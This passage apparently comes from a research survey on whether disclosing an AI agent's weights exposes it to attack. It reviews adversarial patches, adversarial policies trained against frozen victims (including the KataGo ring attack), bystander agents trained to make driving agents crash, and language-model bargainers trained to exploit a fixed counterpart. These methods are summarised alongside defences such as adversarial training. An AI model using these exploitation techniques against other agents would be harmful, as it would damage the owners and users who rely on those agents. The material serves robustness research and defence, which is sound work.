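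The action probabilities let the adversary predict the target's next move. A position that is good for the target is bad for the adversary, so the adversary can reverse the sign of the target's value estimate instead of learning to judge positions from scratch. The target computes both outputs from its final layer's activations, so those activations contain the same information and also encode how the target represents the position. In principle, then, the latent adversary has all the information the full adversary has.

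In the experiment, the target never adapts, the two sides' interests are almost exactly opposed, and the adversary can read the target's internal numbers before choosing its move in the same step. A counterpart with the weights can do this in football by running the copy on what it sees, because both agents see the whole pitch. In a negotiation, the supplier's agent acts on a private prompt, so the manufacturer can compute only the activations that the agent would have under a guessed prompt. Casper and colleagues also penalized randomness in the second half of the targets' training, which probably made the targets easier to predict than an agent that randomizes on purpose.

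Their other experiments gave weaker results. They trained adversaries to make GPT-2, a small language model, write toxic text by altering its activations. White-box adversaries learned faster, but the controls had caught up by 150,000 steps. Even the controls could write into the model's activations, which no counterpart can do to a live agent, so this is poor evidence about negotiation. When they trained a simulated running robot against adversaries to make it more robust, white-box adversaries were not clearly better than black-box ones.

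Casper and colleagues argue that white-box attacks favor defenders, because normally only an agent's developers have its weights and can use them to find and correct flaws. An owner that discloses the weights gives up this advantage, though it keeps the benefit of any testing it did beforehand.

### Attacks built on other networks

If an attack built on one network also works on others, disclosing an agent's weights adds less risk. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the same altered observations often fool different policies trained for the same task. An attacker can train a surrogate network from scratch or teach it to imitate the target, but it needs at least a record of what the target observed and did. A manufacturer sees the supplier's offers but not the private information behind them, so its record is incomplete.

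Evidence from robots suggests that attacks transfer especially well between closely related models. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used the gradients of OpenVLA-7B, a public model that turns camera images and instructions into arm movements, to design a colored patch that disrupts the robot when it appears in view. They then tested the patch on models whose weights they had not used. One, fine-tuned from the same base on four sets of simulated tasks, completed 98.25% of them without the patch and 5.75% with it in view. Four models fine-tuned on one set each fell from an average of 97% to 43.5%. The patch did less damage when the model used to design it had learned from real robot recordings instead of the simulation, with success rates of 40.25% and 61.5% respectively. Lu and colleagues describe transfer to π₀, which has a different base and different training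 data, as substantially harder.

An owner that fine-tunes a public model has therefore already exposed much of its agent, even if it keeps the final weights private. The same results are also a reason not to disclose, because releasing one agent's weights gives attackers a good surrogate for every other agent the owner built on the same base.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, found an attack that transferred better than this. They optimized patches on one robot policy, FastWAM, and tested them on others, with a random patch as a control. The random patch cut FastWAM's success from 95.5% to 62.25%, and one of the optimized patches cut it to 35.25%. On LaWAM, whose weights they didn't use, success fell from 99% to 92.25% with the random patch and to 41.75% with the optimized one. The optimized patch lowered LaWAM's success by about 50 points more than the random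 patch did, but FastWAM's by only 27 points more, even though the attackers had FastWAM's weights. However, they had designed the patch to work across many tasks and policies, and an attacker targeting only FastWAM might have done more with its weights.

Fenaux and colleagues ran a much larger test on image classifiers. They collected 181 models, some of them defended, meaning that their developers had hardened them against adversarial inputs. They then ran nine attacks, building each one on a surrogate and applying it to other models. The table gives the average percentage of images that the targets misclassified in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures:

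| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6.0 | 12.3 |
| Attack built on an undefended surrogate | 77.4 | 14.8 |
| Attack built on a defended surrogate | 25.3 | 20.4 |

Attackers did better when their surrogate matched the defender's choice. A matching surrogate was highly effective against undefended targets. Against defended targets, it raised the error rate by about 8 points, compared with 2.5 points for a mismatched surrogate. The pattern was the same on ImageNet, a larger and harder set of photographs, though the gain against defended targets was smaller.

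Knowing whether the target is defended therefore helps an attacker, and Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to measure how much. In their game, the defender chooses whether to deploy a defended classifier, and the attacker chooses whether to use a defended surrogate. The figures below are for one strong attack on ImageNet and show the percentage of images misclassified, which the attacker wants to raise and the defender wants to lower:

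| | Target undefended | Target defended |
|---|---|---|
| **Surrogate undefended** | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| **Surrogate defended** | 34.84 | 36.41 |

When both choose at once, the defender does best by deploying the undefended model 21.5% of the time, which keeps the attacker from always matching a defended target. The attacker uses an undefended surrogate 5.3% of the time, and the average error is 36.07%. In the leader-follower version, the defender first announces that it will deploy the defended model, the attacker matches it, and the error rises by 0.34 points to 36.41%.

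Across the nine attacks and two image datasets, announcing the choice hurt the defender in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points, and made no difference in the rest. When the attacker could also pick the best of the nine attacks, announcing the choice hurt the defender by 0.18 points on ImageNet and made no difference on CIFAR-10.

These losses arise because the leader has to commit to one model. If it could choose a model at random, publishing the probabilities but keeping the choice secret, the error would stay at 36.07% by the minimax theorem. An owner that sends its weights and then always uses that network is in the same position as the defender that announces its model.

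The harm is also small because the attacker learns only whether the target is defended. Fenaux and colleagues note that attackers with the parameters, or even just query access, do better than those relying on a surrogate. Their games exclude these stronger attacks because owners usually keep the parameters secret. Disclosing the weights removes that protection.

### How much of the risk comes from the weights

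Sending the weights makes a policy's existing flaws easier to find but doesn't create new ones. In the football experiment, the adversaries with activations needed a tenth of the training steps to match the control, which trained without them. They also stayed ahead of the control through all 50 million steps.

Some of that advantage didn't require looking inside the network. The action-and-value adversary also beat the control. A gray-box service could supply the action probabilities it used, though probably not the value estimate. For a bargaining agent with a private prompt, the runnable copy is likely to matter more than the activations, because the counterpart can't compute the agent's live activations without the prompt.

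How much of the risk comes from disclosing the weights depends on what the counterpart could do without them. If the supplier's agent is a lightly fine-tuned public model, the manufacturer can prepare an attack on the public version, so keeping the weights secret protects the supplier only a little. If the agent bargains with thousands of strangers a day, a determined attacker can practice on it directly, and having the weights mostly saves time. But if the supplier trained its own network and negotiates with the manufacturer once a year, the manufacturer gets one trial a year without the weights and can run millions with them, so nearly all of the risk comes from disclosure.

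In that last case, the supplier could instead offer a test service that limits queries. The manufacturer could still simulate its few thousand years, which takes far fewer runs than the football adversaries needed. But the manufacturer would have to trust that the service runs the same network as the live agent. With the file, it could at least check the agent's later actions against its own copy.

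## Opponents trained against a frozen copy

A manufacturer that can run the supplier's agent a million times can train its own agent against the copy instead of searching for a winning message by hand. Researchers call such an agent an adversarial policy. It is trained to beat one fixed opponent, the victim, using ordinary moves in the game they share. Unlike the attackers in the Atari experiments, it cannot edit the victim's observations, so it has to act in ways that make the victim observe something it handles badly.

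Long training against one opponent might also just produce a stronger player, which would prove nothing about the victim. Matches against other players can test for this. If skill alone decides games, an agent that beats KataGo should also beat everyone KataGo beats. The adversaries that Wang and colleagues trained beat KataGo, and KataGo beats strong human players, but human amateurs beat the adversaries. This circular, or non-transitive, ranking shows that the adversaries win because of a weakness in KataGo and not because they play Go well.

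### Why a fixed opponent is easier to beat

When two agents learn at the same time, each one's best strategy keeps changing because the other keeps changing. Training against a frozen copy removes this difficulty. Suppose the manufacturer makes one final offer in each negotiation for a part worth 100 to it, and the supplier's agent accepts 62 in 30% of cases, 70 in 90% and 80 in 99%. These offers earn the manufacturer 11.4, 27 and 19.8 on average. It can find the best of the three by trying each a few hundred times on the copy, and 70 stays the best for as long as the supplier runs the same file. If the supplier's agent kept learning, it might start to refuse 70 after seeing it often enough.

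Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, state the general rule. In a two-player game, the next state depends on the current state and on both players' actions. If the victim's policy π_v never changes, its action is a random draw whose odds depend only on the state, so the attacker can treat it as part of the game's rules:

T_α(s, a) = T(s, a, a_v), with a_v drawn from π_v(· | s)

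T gives the next state s′ in the original game, and T_α gives it for the adversary's action a alone. This leaves a one-player game, the problem that ordinary reinforcement learning solves. The adversary does not need a formula for T_α, because it can play the game and observe the outcomes. In a negotiation, the state includes the whole conversation so far, so the method also covers a victim that remembers earlier offers.

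A disclosed weights file is a fixed target because it doesn't change after the owner sends it. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining can't introduce new faults. In that case, the live agent is a fixed target too.

### Simulated robots that lose to a fallen opponent

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained in pairs, by self-play, for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as its victim, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversaries could play the victim an unlimited number of times and observe its actions, but they never used its weights.

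In one of the games, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The blocker that had trained alongside the runner won 47% of matches. The adversary won 86% without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without touching it.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent from the runner by replacing the blocker's position in its observations with a fixed, typical value. The blinded runner won 99% of its games against the adversary, but the ordinary blocker's win rate against it rose from 47% to 78%. This shows that the adversary had been winning through its effect on the runner's observations, not by physically blocking it.

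The victims' activations, the numbers inside their networks, support the same conclusion. Gleave and colleagues recorded them during games against a normal opponent, fitted a statistical model to them, and used it to judge how typical the activations were in games against other opponents. The adversary produced the least typical activations, slightly less typical than those produced by a randomly moving opponent, and they also varied more from one moment to the next. But an opponent can't win just by behaving strangely. A blocker that moved at random, or didn't move at all, won less than 1% of its games against the runner, whereas the adversary had found particular strange positions that made the runner fail.

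The attack did not work everywhere. In a sumo game between humanoid robots, where a player that falls loses, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but two others lost only 62% and 45% of their games, fewer than they lost to ordinary opponents. Adversaries did poorly in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because the victim sees only 15 numbers describing a four-legged opponent's pose, compared with 24 for a humanoid, so the adversary has fewer inputs to manipulate. Two kinds of body are weak evidence that attacks work better when the adversary controls more of the victim's input. If that rule holds, a bargaining agent that reads free text would be more vulnerable, since its counterpart controls thousands of words of input.

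### The attack on KataGo

The robots were far from expert, so a stronger policy might have fewer flaws of this kind. Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

KataGo can play straight from its network's move probabilities, or it can look ahead first. In each step of looking ahead, called a visit, it follows promising moves from the current position until it reaches a position it hasn't examined, runs the network there, and uses the result to update its estimates of the moves that led there. At 4,096 visits per move, it does this about 4,096 times before placing a stone.

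Go programs normally train by playing copies of themselves, but the attackers trained their adversary against the frozen KataGo. The adversary learned only from positions where it was its turn, so that it would learn to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.

They also changed how the adversary looks ahead. A Go program normally assumes that its opponent would choose the same moves it would, which is a poor assumption when the aim is to exploit the opponent's mistakes. Whenever KataGo was to move in the adversary's search, the adversary drew the move from KataGo's own network. This left out the search that KataGo does before it moves. A more exact version also simulated that search, but it multiplied the computation by KataGo's number of visits.

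Finally, they raised the difficulty gradually, because an adversary that starts from random weights and loses every game learns slowly. KataGo's developers publish saved copies of the network, called checkpoints, from throughout its training. The adversary first played an old checkpoint and moved to a newer one each time its win rate passed a threshold. It then faced the newest network with more and more search.

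The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. A Go game ends when both players pass, and this adversary led KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. Training the adversary took 20.4 GPU-days, 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. But the attack was fragile. When KataGo searched with just eight visits, the adversary won 15% of games, or 88% if it simulated KataGo's search exactly. After KataGo was given a hand-written rule against premature passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 games, and KataGo remained about as strong as before.

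Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched version and got an adversary with an entirely different strategy. It induces KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the group. For most of such a game KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above 99%, and it often notices the danger only one move before the capture. These are the results, with the adversary searching 600 visits per move:

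| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Unpatched | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At ten million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search protects it only slowly, since about 2,400 times as much search lowered the adversary's win rate from 97% to 72%. The 72% comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Searching beyond 600 visits did not help the adversary, which fits the idea that it had learned a trap and was not out-calculating KataGo.

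The ring attack used 14% of the computing that had gone into KataGo's training, or about six years of work for one graphics processor. That is far more than a parts manufacturer would use to get a better price.

Timbers and colleagues had attacked a private copy of AlphaZero, whose training method KataGo follows, in much the same way. Their attacker also looked ahead using the victim's own network, and they too raised the victim's search in stages. The attacker won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits, where Wang and colleagues estimate that AlphaZero plays at least as well as a top-200 professional. Together, the two results make it unlikely that the fault lies in some detail of KataGo's code, but it could still lie in the training method the two programs share.

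### What the attackers needed, and who else could use the result

The Go attackers used only gray-box access, although KataGo's weights were public. An agent that has the weights could therefore do at least as well.

It is hard to say how much more the adversary would have gained in Go from access to KataGo's weights. Wang and colleagues think that starting from random weights helped, because it pushed the adversary to explore odd strategies. An adversary that started from KataGo's own weights might have become a better ordinary player. In the football experiment by Casper and colleagues, by contrast, reading the target's activations sped up training about tenfold.

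The number of runs matters more. A game of 250 moves gives the adversary about 125 turns. At 600 visits a turn, it examines 75,000 positions, and KataGo's network has to supply the move probabilities in about half of them. Through a test service limited to ten queries a second, a single training game would have taken the attackers about an hour, but having the weights file removes that limit. The robot adversaries needed far fewer queries. A service providing ten actions a second would have given them their 20 million steps in just over three weeks.

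Enthusiasts and professionals had played against KataGo and studied its games since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited either weakness before a training run against a copy found both.

A weakness found in one program can also exist in others. Without further training, the ring adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. The rates are low partly because the adversary's search kept predicting the moves KataGo would have made. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to apply the idea without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, in some cases after giving it a head start of nine stones, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero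 when each searched 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the idea against several more Go programs.

The owners of those programs had not given the attackers anything. If suppliers build their agents in similar ways, a supplier that publishes its agent's weights may reveal weaknesses in the other suppliers' agents as well as its own.

Weaknesses also change as a network trains. An adversary trained to beat KataGo's newest network did well against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training but badly against a much earlier one. Adversaries that learned to beat the early checkpoint mostly failed against the later ones. A supplier that retrains its agent may therefore stop some attacks from working, but KataGo's developers later trained it on ring positions and found the ring attack hard to eliminate.

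### Other competitive games

Trained exploiters have also succeeded outside Go and robotics. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test in the fighting game Street Fighter that froze the highest-rated player from each of several training methods and trained a new agent against each one. The new agents eventually won more than half their games against every frozen player. Some of the methods train a whole population of opponents to stop players from cycling among the same strategies. Most of the players from these methods were harder to exploit than one trained only as a single player, but none was close to an equilibrium. A win rate above one half is a much weaker result than those in Go, because it shows only that a better reply exists, not that the frozen player collapses.

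Results in the bluffing game Liar's Poker look more encouraging. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), exploiters trained against frozen versions of an agent called Solly earned about one point a round when Solly had trained for only 10,000 steps, and less and less against later versions. However, these earnings are only lower bounds on how exploitable Solly is. The poker attacks by Timbers and colleagues illustrate that a weak attack can make a player look safe, so part of the decline may come from exploiters failing to find weaknesses that later versions still had.

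An attacker can also search for bad situations without training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) does this with TiZero, an agent that plays simulated football. The search program places the players and ball on the pitch and measures how much better a reference player does from there than TiZero. To avoid finding the same flaw repeatedly, it divides the pitch into 160 areas and keeps the worst case with the ball in each. It then alters these cases slightly and tests them again. One of the failures it found involved the offside rule.

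This method suits an honest reader of the weights better than an attacker. A manufacturer could use it to map the conditions under which the supplier's agent breaks a promise. An attacker could only bring about those conditions through its own moves.

### When the two sides' interests are not opposed

Training an attacker to win and training it to make the victim lose are equivalent in a zero-sum game like Go, but they produce very different behavior in the parts negotiation. An agent trained only to minimize the supplier's profit would refuse every offer, leaving both the supplier and the manufacturer with nothing. An agent trained to maximize the manufacturer's profit would look for the lowest price the copy accepts.

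Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call the first kind of behavior self-sabotage. They illustrate it with a small cooperative game of the following form, in which both players receive the number shown:

| | Partner picks X | Partner picks Y | Partner spoils the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Victim picks X** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Victim picks Y** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

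An adversary that wants to hurt the victim spoils the job every time. This teaches the victim's owner nothing, because no policy does well against such a partner. Lauffer and colleagues therefore require the adversary to be rational, in the sense that its policy π_a must be a best response to at least one policy π′ that the victim could have played:

minimize u_v(π_v, π_a) over π_a, subject to π_a ∈ BR(π′) for some π′

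Here u_v is the victim's payoff and BR(π′) is the set of best responses to π′. Spoiling the job is never a best response, so the rule excludes it. If the victim always picks X, the worst partner the rule allows picks Y, which is sensible if it expects the victim to pick Y. The victim's owner now learns that the agent depends on its partner guessing X. A victim that picks each option half the time gets 0.5 on average from any rational partner.

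Checking the rule directly would require searching through every possible π′. Rational Policy Gradient avoids this search by using a helper network called a manipulator. The adversary trains with the manipulator as its partner and tries only to maximize its reward. The manipulator plays so that the adversary learns behavior that works badly with the victim. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator and pair the adversary with the victim.

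One experiment used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and a score. A cook trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with an adversary trained against it. The cook had learned to play with a partner that circled the kitchen clockwise, as it did. The adversary went counterclockwise, and the two stood still, blocking each other's way.

In a second game, in which the players collect matching coins, the victim's score depended heavily on how the adversary was found. A victim trained by self-play scored 0.98 in training and 0.96 against an adversary from the basic version of the method, which makes it look safe. It scored only 0.16 against an adversary from another version, which searches for partners that do well with a different agent but not with the victim.

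The score of 4.6 measures how poorly two competent agents can do together when they haven't trained together. It doesn't measure what a self-interested counterpart would do to the cook, because that counterpart would get 4.6 as well. Disclosure makes this kind of failure less likely. A cook that had the victim's weights could train against the copy, discover that it moves clockwise, and do the same. The kind of training that exploits a Go program would here produce a good partner.

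Some people profit from a victim's failure even when the game gives them no reason to want it. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an attacker who wants a competitor's self-driving cars to crash. They trained bystanders, which take no part in the victim's task, to make the victim fail in the strategy game StarCraft II and in a driving simulator. A bystander doesn't know what the victim is rewarded for, so they trained it on visible signs of trouble, namely damage to the victim and delays to its task. They report that the victims' win rate fell by 87 to 96% on four StarCraft maps, and by 80% and 40% in two driving scenarios.

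Training the bystanders took about two million episodes on one of the maps, more than anyone could run on a real road. An owner that sends its weights to a trustworthy partner therefore also has to consider who else might get them.

### Language models that trade and bargain

Knowing a lot about the other side doesn't automatically lead to a better deal. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told language-model negotiators what their counterpart wanted. The models' written reasoning showed an early and accurate understanding of these preferences, but this did not reliably improve their results. They made concessions that pleased the other side without asking for something valuable in return. Giving a language model the supplier's preferences, or even its weights, may therefore achieve little unless the model is also trained to exploit them.

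In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) held a language-model seller fixed and trained a buyer, based on the same 30-billion-weight model, to bargain with it over 802 everyday products. The buyer's reward was the share it kept of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost. On 128 products not used in training, the untrained model kept 24% of the gap in the deals it made, and the trained one kept 84%. For a part that costs 60 to make and is worth 100 to the buyer, the price would be about 90 before training and about 66 after.

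The buyer first learned to open with very low offers. The seller then walked away more and more often, and the buyer stopped improving until it learned to make more moderate opening offers and argue for them over several turns. Its deal rate on the new products rose from 73% before training to 92% after.

This buyer may be an adversarial policy or just a good bargainer. Liu and colleagues also tested it with a seller it hadn't trained against, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It earned a reward of 0.41, compared with 0.18 for a GPT-5.4 buyer, though it closed fewer deals (75% compared with 91%). Because it also did better against an unfamiliar seller, much of what it learned must be general skill. Its reward was still lower than the 0.77 it earned against the seller it trained with. That could mean that some of its skill was specific to that seller, or only that GPT-5.4 bargains harder, and the experiment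 can't separate the two.

General skill helps a lot in these markets, even without training against a particular opponent. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that larger models got bigger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers. A supplier that compares its results before and after disclosing its weights should allow for this, or it may attribute losses to the disclosure that it would have suffered against any stronger model.

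*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) gives a clearer case of exploitation. A small language model with 7 billion weights was trained against a much larger frozen one, GPT-OSS-120B, in Trust-and-Split, a game that mixes common and opposed interests. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the larger one, and its reward kept rising while the larger model's fell. The same happened with GPT-5 nano, a commercial model whose weights OpenAI keeps private, so playing many games against a model was enough to learn to exploit it without seeing its weights.

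The same training instead produced cooperation when the learner faced agents that, like tit-for-tat, return cooperation and retaliate against defection. The learner failed to exploit these agents and learned to cooperate because cooperating earned the highest reward. This result demonstrates the argument for the conditional cooperator with trained networks, and shows that what a self-interested learner gains from a frozen copy depends on which behavior the copy rewards.

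Language models are also weak at the randomizing that protects an agent in games like matching coins. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) measured this in a version where the prizes are unequal. For each prompt, it used half of a model's replies to choose the opponent's best action and the other half to see what that action earned. The gains are percentages of what the opponent would get in equilibrium:

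| Model | Gain when the model chooses unaided | Gain when it can use a randomizer |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2 | 13.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8 | −1.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9 | 6.6 |

The negative figure is within the margin of error of zero. The analysis was planned after the replies were collected, so the exact numbers call for some caution, but the drop is large for every model. To exploit these habits, a counterpart needs many replies to the same prompt. It can collect them from a copy running the right prompt, but not from a live negotiation.

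### How far the Go evidence carries

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be hard to beat. It was far better than any human and had trained only against opponents that were trying to win. If a policy like that has a fatal weakness, a bargaining agent that never trained against a serious opponent probably has several. But Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs could be unusually vulnerable. Successful attacks may also be overrepresented, since a training run that finds no weakness makes a less interesting paper.

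Go is also a convenient game to attack because both players see the whole board, the rules are exact, and a computer can simulate any number of games exactly. The manufacturer in the parts negotiation would have to guess the supplier's prompt and train against its network under that guess. The bargaining experiment by Liu and colleagues gives some idea of how much a wrong guess lowers the reward, because they changed the seller's instructions after training the buyer. The buyer's reward was 0.77 against the ordinary seller, 0.70 when the seller begged, 0.50 when it insulted the buyer and 0.12 when it refused nearly every offer. A GPT-5.4 buyer also earned less against each of the changed sellers, and about zero against the one that refused nearly every offer, so part of the drop reflects a tougher seller rather than a wrong guess. The trained buyer kept an advantage over GPT-5.4 throughout.

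The possible losses also differ. A Go program that falls for a trap loses the whole game, whereas the seller in that experiment could not sell below cost because ordinary software around the model intercepted any reply that tried to. If the supplier's agent has the same protection and would have sold at 80 without disclosure, a perfectly trained opponent can take at most 20 per part from it. That limit covers the price but not the promise to reserve capacity, which no simple numerical check can enforce.

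## Whether a policy can be hardened before it is shown

Before sending the weights, the supplier could train opponents against its own agent and then train the agent against whatever they find, a method called adversarial training. In Go, this works quickly against any particular attack. But the manufacturer receives the final version of the agent and can start a new search against it, so the agent has to withstand attackers that didn't exist while it was training.

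Tseng, McLean and colleagues propose three measures of a policy's robustness to attack in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). A policy is human-robust if it never makes a losing mistake that a person of ordinary skill, taking over at that moment, would reliably avoid. Its training-compute robustness is the least compute needed to train an opponent that beats it at a chosen rate while using no more compute per move than the policy does. Its inference-compute robustness is how fast its results against an attacker improve when it gets more time per move.

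Training-compute robustness comes closest to what an owner wants to know before disclosing, because it measures the training budget B at which the losses start. Experiments can only give an upper limit for B, since a better method might succeed with less compute. A counterpart with the weights can also play a copy of the policy and win half its games without any training. In a game like Go this gives it no advantage, so the budgets that matter are those that lift its win rate well above one half.

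### KataGo's training against the ring attack

In mid-December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way, keeping the share small to preserve KataGo's strength in normal games. The original ring adversary lost all 50 test games against the May 2023 network, even though KataGo searched only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the hardened networks. It won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits. The retrained adversary still captured a ring, but in a slightly different way.

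Tseng and colleagues then tested later KataGo networks and two defenses of their own: nine rounds of attack and defense, and a different type of neural network. The table shows how newly trained attackers, all searching 600 visits per move, did against each hardened network. The last column is the computing used to train the attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, divided by the computing used to train the network it attacked.

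| Hardened network | Attacker | Network's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
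| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Fresh, from an early adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Fresh, from the ring adversary | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| New network type | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

KataGo's developers had meanwhile added ring positions found by online players to its training, until these made up a few tenths of a percent of the training games. The December 2023 network had trained this way for a year. To find an attack that did not use rings, Tseng and colleagues started one attacker from an early version of the ring adversary that had not yet learned to make them. It found the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier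 board position forbids that capture, which lets the attacker save a group it had lost. One of the network's inputs marks the moves this rule forbids, but KataGo still gives up the stones.

In February 2024 KataGo's developers added positions from both new attacks to its training. Against the May 2024 network, the retrained ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then needed 293 GPU-days, about a month on ten GPUs, to train an attacker that beat this network with a larger, oblong ring. This attacker did better than the previous year's, but they suspect the older one had settled by chance on a kind of ring that was hard to improve, so the difference doesn't show that hardening made KataGo easier to beat.

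Since then, KataGo's website has announced a larger type of network, in May 2024, and published two strong new models, in March and April 2026. The April model has the highest reliable rating. These ratings come from games among KataGo's own networks, none of which was trained to exploit another, so they don't show whether the ring weakness is gone. The table has no attacks on these models either.

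In July 2026, the top-ranked player Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1 with a head start of two stones after studying it for months, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Some analysts had thought he might need six. But he won the deciding game with calm territorial play, and a professional commentator credited ten years of training with Go programs. The match may show that studying a public policy helps, but it isn't evidence about the ring attack.

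### Nine rounds of attack and defense

KataGo's developers may have used too few attack positions, so Tseng and colleagues trained the unhardened 2022 network with 18% of its games against the ring adversary and the rest against itself. They then retrained the adversary against the improved network, and alternated these two steps for nine rounds.

In every round, the network soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest attacker at 256 visits. It kept beating the attackers from earlier rounds as long as it used at least 16 visits. But the ninth attacker, which the network never trained against, beat it and all its earlier versions.

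All nine attackers won with rings, varying the ring's size and position and the shape of the small group inside it. A human player can answer every variation the same way, by capturing the inside group before losing the ring, and an amateur can do this nearly every time. The network learned to handle particular rings without learning this general answer.

A real counterpart would be in a weaker position than the ninth attacker, which was developed from eight earlier ones that only the hardener had. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two new attackers without access to any of the intermediate networks. These are the attackers that won 81% and 91% of their games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits they won only 4% and 5%, and their progress had stalled. The original ring adversary had won 97% of its games against the unhardened network with the same number of visits.

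This is the most encouraging result for an owner that wants to disclose. Hardening plus deep search held off two new attackers, one with 211 GPU-days of new training and the other with about 1,240. But the ninth attacker shows that winning strategies existed at that depth and at sixteen times that depth, so the result doesn't prove that disclosure is safe. Training progress is also hard to predict. The original ring adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. An owner that hardens its agent should at least keep its attackers private, since they would give a counterpart a head start.

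Hardening made the network somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the original network won 66% of its games against the hardened one, though both remained far stronger than any human. Go has no built-in conflict between playing well and resisting attack, because every opponent wants to win. The supplier's bargaining agent would face such a conflict, because training it against thousands of cheating buyers may also teach it to turn down honest ones.

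### Changing the type of network

KataGo uses a convolutional network, whose layers combine information from neighboring points on the board. KataGo's main developer had suggested that such a network learns a local method of judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. A vision transformer divides the board into small patches and can relate any patch to any other in a single layer. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play, using 563 GPU-days of compute. With deep search, it reached the level of top human professionals and won two of three games against professional players.

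The original ring adversary, which had never played this network, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After 409 GPU-days of further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Training the adversary took 4.7 times as much computing in total as training the network, but mostly because the network was trained so briefly. The further training alone took about 73% as much computing as training the network.

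The transformer became both stronger and more vulnerable to the ring attack as it trained. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution isn't the cause, which leaves self-play or deep learning in general as the possible explanation. A network that plays only equally strong opponents may settle on a way of judging groups that no opponent in training challenges. If so, a supplier cannot expect to fix its agent by choosing a different architecture and training it in the same way.

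### Training against many kinds of opponent

If the problem comes from self-play, an owner could train its agent against a varied population of opponents. In league training, the main agent plays past versions of itself and opponents trained to exploit it. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) build a set of policies by repeatedly adding a best response to a mixture of those already in the set.

The Street Fighter experiment in *Reinforcement Learning* tested both methods, and *FightLadder* (2024), where it first appeared, reports the win rates. Exploiters won 99% of their rounds against a network trained only against the game's built-in opponent, and between 88% and 100% against networks from five two-player training methods. They won 94% against league-trained networks in both seats, compared with 96% and 91% against two agents that learned by playing each other.

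League training used about 14 times as many steps as that simple method. It produced a much better player, rated about 600 points higher in the left-hand seat, which predicts winning roughly 97% of rounds. The extra training therefore improved ordinary play far more than worst-case play. But the game's built-in opponents outrated most of these policies, and human players beat them fairly consistently by defending and timing low kicks, so the experiment can't show how a population would affect a policy as strong as KataGo.

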